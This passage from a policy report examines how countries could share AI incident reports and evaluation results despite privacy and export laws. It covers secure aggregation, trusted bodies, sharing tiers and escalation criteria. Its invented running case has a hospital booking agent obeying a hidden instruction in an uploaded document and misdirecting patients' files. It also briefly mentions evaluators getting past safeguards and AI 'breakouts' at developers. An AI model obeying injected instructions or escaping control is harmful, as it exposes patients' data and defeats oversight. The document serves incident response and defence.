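| Design | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves | Information it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
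| Short record without names, in a common format | Privacy law; mismatched definitions | Reluctance to report | Logs, the wording of attacks, the means to check the cause |
| Queries that each country answers from its own records | Transfer restrictions on logs | Every country needs staff and compatible records | Anything nobody thought to ask about |
| Trusted body with restricted access | Fear of publication and of competitors | Transfer, secrecy and export laws | Little for the body's analysts, most of the detail for everyone else |
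| Legal gateway in a treaty or statute | Bans and legal doubt | Unwilling companies; years of negotiation | Little |
| Urgent alert, with a fuller report later | Delay | Uncertainty about the cause | Nearly everything except the version, the danger and a stopgap |

### A short record in a common format

In the simplest design, the hospital fills in a standard form, removes whatever could identify a patient and sends the form to the pool. The pool could use the OECD framework by Perset and colleagues for the form, but should make the optional model version field mandatory. Without the model version, a foreign analyst could not tell whether two hospitals had the same fault.

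In the invented case, the record might state the week, the country and the model version. It might also state that a booking agent followed an instruction in an uploaded document and attached files to the wrong letters, that this affected between 10 and 50 patients, and that the firm restored the previous version and removed the agent's ability to attach files. An analyst in France could search French reports for the version involved, warn clinics that use it and recommend the same fix.

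The French analyst could not check whether the update caused the fault, because nobody had uploaded the previous version, which may also have obeyed hidden instructions. The record also omits the letters that the agent handled correctly, so the analyst could not tell how common the fault was. Duplicate reports are easier to deal with, because the pool's staff could give the hospital an event number to pass on to its suppliers.

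### Sending the question instead of the logs

Countries can also leave the logs where they are and send a query to them. Members first agree on the query, usually a short program, so that everyone counts the same way. Each hospital then runs the program on its own logs and returns only the totals, much as the teams in the Alzheimer's project share results instead of patients' records.

Suppose the French analyst asks German hospitals how many letters went out with the wrong file, and gets these invented answers:

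| Model version | Had the patient uploaded a document? | Letters sent | Letters with the wrong file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | No | 28,000 | 1 |
| Previous | Yes | 12,000 | 1 |
| Updated | No | 28,000 | 1 |
| Updated | Yes | 12,000 | 36 |

With the updated model and an uploaded document, about one letter in 333 went wrong, compared with at most one in 12,000 in every other group. These rates are much better evidence about the cause than the short record, although attackers might have started planting instructions in the same month as the update. The analyst still wouldn't know the wording of the hidden instruction, and would have to trust that the hospitals ran the program honestly.

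The GDPR's transfer rules do not cover totals that identify nobody. A Chinese hospital could probably also answer a foreign request for such totals, since no foreigner would log in to its files, but it would need official approval if the request came from a law-enforcement body.

Small totals are riskier, because someone can subtract one from another. If one total shows that 12 patients at a clinic received a wrong letter, and another shows that 11 of them do not have a certain rare illness, the twelfth does. For this reason, statistical offices often withhold small counts, such as those below five. That would barely affect the table above, but it would hide rare faults. In the earlier example of a fault that produces an average of one report a year in each of five countries, a country would reach five reports in only about 0.4% of years.

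Secure aggregation lets countries pool their report counts and compute the total without revealing any individual count. Each pair of countries agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Say Germany has one report, France none and Japan two. Germany and France agree on 57, Germany and Japan on 20, and France and Japan on 31.

- Germany sends 1 + 57 + 20 = 78.
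- France sends 0 − 57 + 31 = −26.
- Japan sends 2 − 20 − 31 = −49.

The secret numbers cancel out, so the pool gets a total of 3, enough to raise the alarm in the earlier example. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a far larger range. If Japan drops out after the others have sent their figures, the total is meaningless and they must start again. France and Japan could also work out Germany's count by sharing what they know with each other.

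In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado similarly argue that combining aggregated patterns from several AI developers would improve detection even before a full data-sharing system exists. They also point out that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence services and journalists instead.

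An analyst also has to suspect a problem before querying for it. If the analyst asks only about attachments, the answers will not reveal that the same update made the agent cancel appointments. Pools therefore need short written reports to find new kinds of failure, and can then use queries to investigate them.

### Restricted access and legal gateways

A trusted body could hold full reports and let only approved people read them, as the nuclear reporting system does. Its staff could compare reports from two competing developers without showing either company the other's. Investigators who needed a hospital's logs could read them on the body's computers and take away only their conclusions.

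Sending the file to such a body is still a disclosure, and often a transfer abroad, so the body's location and legal status matter. Sending German logs to the OECD would count as a transfer abroad, while sending them to a foundation in the EU would not.

EU and Chinese law also favour different kinds of body. A Chinese hospital can more easily share records with a body that has no enforcement powers, but under Article 78 of the AI Act such a body would have to get confidential European records from companies and hospitals rather than from the authorities.

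A treaty or statute could remove this conflict by specifying who may send and receive records, what recipients may use them for and when they must delete them. It is the only one of these designs that could make routine exchange of logs between regulators clearly lawful. The countries would not need identical laws. Chin and colleagues describe legal interoperability, in which governments coordinate different rules, as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation.

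Companies would still fear lawsuits even with a gateway, so the treaty should also limit the use of reports in court. Negotiations could take years. In the meantime, the EU or a member state could pass a law that recognises international cooperation on AI safety as an important public interest. That would strengthen the case for using the GDPR's public-interest exception in an emergency, though not for routine transfers.

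### Which evaluation information to share with whom

De-identification does little for evaluation results, so institutes have to decide how widely to share each part. In 2025 Thurnherr proposed three tiers for the British and American institutes when they deal with the international network:

- **Share by default:** definitions of an AI incident, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software such as Britain's Inspect platform, and lessons about running an institute.
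- **Decide case by case:** unfinished research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results for models already on the market.
- **Share only under high trust:** results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, private datasets, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers.

Information belongs in the first tier if it is clearly neither proprietary nor dangerous to leak, and in the third if it is clearly proprietary or dangerous to leak. Unclear cases go in the second tier.

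An item can change tier over time. Sharing the British institute's score of 83 would require high trust until the developer released the model, and a case-by-case decision afterwards. Thurnherr expects the scheme to need frequent revision, for example if governments gain the power to compel companies to share. He also concedes that its categories are too broad, because results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another. The scheme weighs only the benefits of sharing and the harm of a leak, so an institute would still have to check whether export controls or its contract with the developer allowed the disclosure.

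Canada's innovation department is more willing to share test methods. Its default is maximum transparency, and it suggests that evaluators could securely send other institutes in the network accounts of how they got past a model's safeguards. For dangerous test questions, it recommends that evaluators share a general description of the question set, an explanation of how they built and checked it, and perhaps some invented examples, rather than the questions themselves. It also recommends keeping a large part of every set unpublished.

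For the invented evaluation, this would add a description of the break-in tasks and a few harmless examples to the score. A foreign institute could judge whether the tasks were relevant, but might still misread the score. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of solving any given task on one attempt. If attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task within three attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.45)³ ≈ 0.83

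Two institutes could report scores of 45 and 83 out of 100 for the same model just because they allowed different numbers of attempts. The number of attempts reveals nothing about how to attack a computer, so evaluators can usually publish it even if they keep their prompts secret. According to the network's guidance, which UK AISI summarises, comparison also requires the model's settings and the scoring criteria.

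Institutes could also publish the scores of a publicly downloadable model on their secret tests. If that model scored 40 on the British tasks and 60 on a Japanese set, readers could infer that the Japanese tasks were probably easier. The comparison would be less reliable if the model were unusually good at one kind of task.

A query in place would give a more direct comparison. The Japanese institute could send its test to London, where the British institute would run it on the unreleased model and return only the score. Both institutes would then have results from the same questions, and the model would stay where it was. But export controls might apply to the Japanese questions because they would cross a border, and the developer would have to agree to the additional test.

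### Urgent alerts and the test for an international response

A hospital needs to know within hours that a model update is dangerous, but engineers may need weeks to explain why. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) separates these two tasks. Under the proposal, developers define reportable incidents in advance. When one occurs, they promptly notify a government agency, which works to contain it. Developers improve their safeguards afterwards.

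An alert about the hospital's agent could name the model version and advise clinics to stop it from attaching files, without including patient data or trade secrets. The alert might be wrong, and attackers would learn from it that a weakness existed, so the sender should include a stopgap that users can apply at once. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that governments agree before a crisis on coordination protocols and the "red lines" that would activate them. They could then respond without waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

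Governments would also need a way to decide which incidents to raise abroad. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria that assessors go through in order, sorting incidents into three groups. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should get information or support, and "discard" means it needs no international response.

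| Criterion | Question | Invented hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI contribute to the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules cover this use of AI? | Yes |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did AI give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did the weights of a dangerous model leak, or has the developer lost control? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Yes, if a French clinic reports the same fault within about 30 days |
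| 5. Harm | Is the harm severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)? | Probably not |
| 6. Spread | Does the incident's spread call for international coordination? | Yes, while clinics abroad use the update |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others? | Probably not |
| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm that could occur elsewhere? | No |

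The immediate triggers apply even if no one has been hurt. They follow the WHO's rule that countries must report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few cases there are. The time limit for linking incidents is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar ways of using AI, and 90 for similar behaviour in unrelated models, which takes longer to notice.

To test for spread, assessors first check whether harm has occurred in at least two countries, in which case the incident escalates. If it hasn't, they check whether the harm is still spreading, whether it can cross borders, and whether containing it requires action in another country. In the hospital case, other clinics still use the update and the American developer has to correct it, so the incident escalates even before a French clinic reports anything. If no foreign action were needed, the incident would escalate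 only if the spreading harm was irreversible, and would otherwise lead to an alert. If the harm had stopped spreading, assessors would move on to criterion 7.

These steps come from the fuller companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, and would escalate a case with just two misdirected letters, one in Germany and one in France. The shorter paper requires severe harm as well as spread, unless an immediate trigger applies, and its criteria would lead only to an alert here. An alert seems more sensible, since the clinics need a warning but governments do not need to manage a crisis.

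Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten cases. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. They had no independent list of the right answers, so the exercise shows how the criteria work but not how often they lead to the right decision. Some results also seem to depend on the assessor. The paper reports that sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok passed the severity test once assessors counted them together, though they did not reach level 4 in any single category.

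Most of the criteria require no patient data. To link the German and French incidents, assessors need the model version, the dates and a description, all of which can leave either country freely. The larger problem is that few people collect this information. The companion paper notes that the AI Incident Database has no field for an application's name, and that reports rarely identify the model version. It adds that only a central body with reports from several developers could spot similar behaviour in unrelated models.

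The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, already requires cross-border notice when an incident affects two or more member states. DORA, an EU law on financial firms' computer systems, has a similar rule. Neither law provides for such coordination with countries outside the EU.

### Thin records and missing countries

A short record without logs, attack methods or a confirmed cause can help engineers decide where to look, although they cannot repair a model using only a code for "obeyed an uploaded instruction". If investigators found five serious patterns in a pool of 1,000 short reports, they would need logs for only a few of the cases, and the GDPR's exceptions might allow those logs to be shared. This approach would still miss failures too unusual to describe in a standard form, which is a good reason to include a written account in each record.

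The harder objection to answer is that a voluntary pool may attract countries that already cooperate and leave out the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists incentives to disclose and global harmonisation among the difficulties of managing AI incidents.

Pool members can still learn about American and Chinese models from people who use them in member countries. In the earlier example where reports were unevenly spread, even a pool without the largest source was far more likely to raise the alarm than a small country working alone. Members can also make reporting a condition of selling AI systems in their markets, as the EU does, and their institutes can test any model that developers release for download.

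Users cannot report what happens inside a developer before a model's release, when several of the breakouts of 2026 occurred. Members would need that information from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, although the US government did not. The governments that signed it promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. An engineer in San Francisco could perhaps use one to report a near miss to the French or British government, but neither government's promise would protect that engineer from being fired in California.
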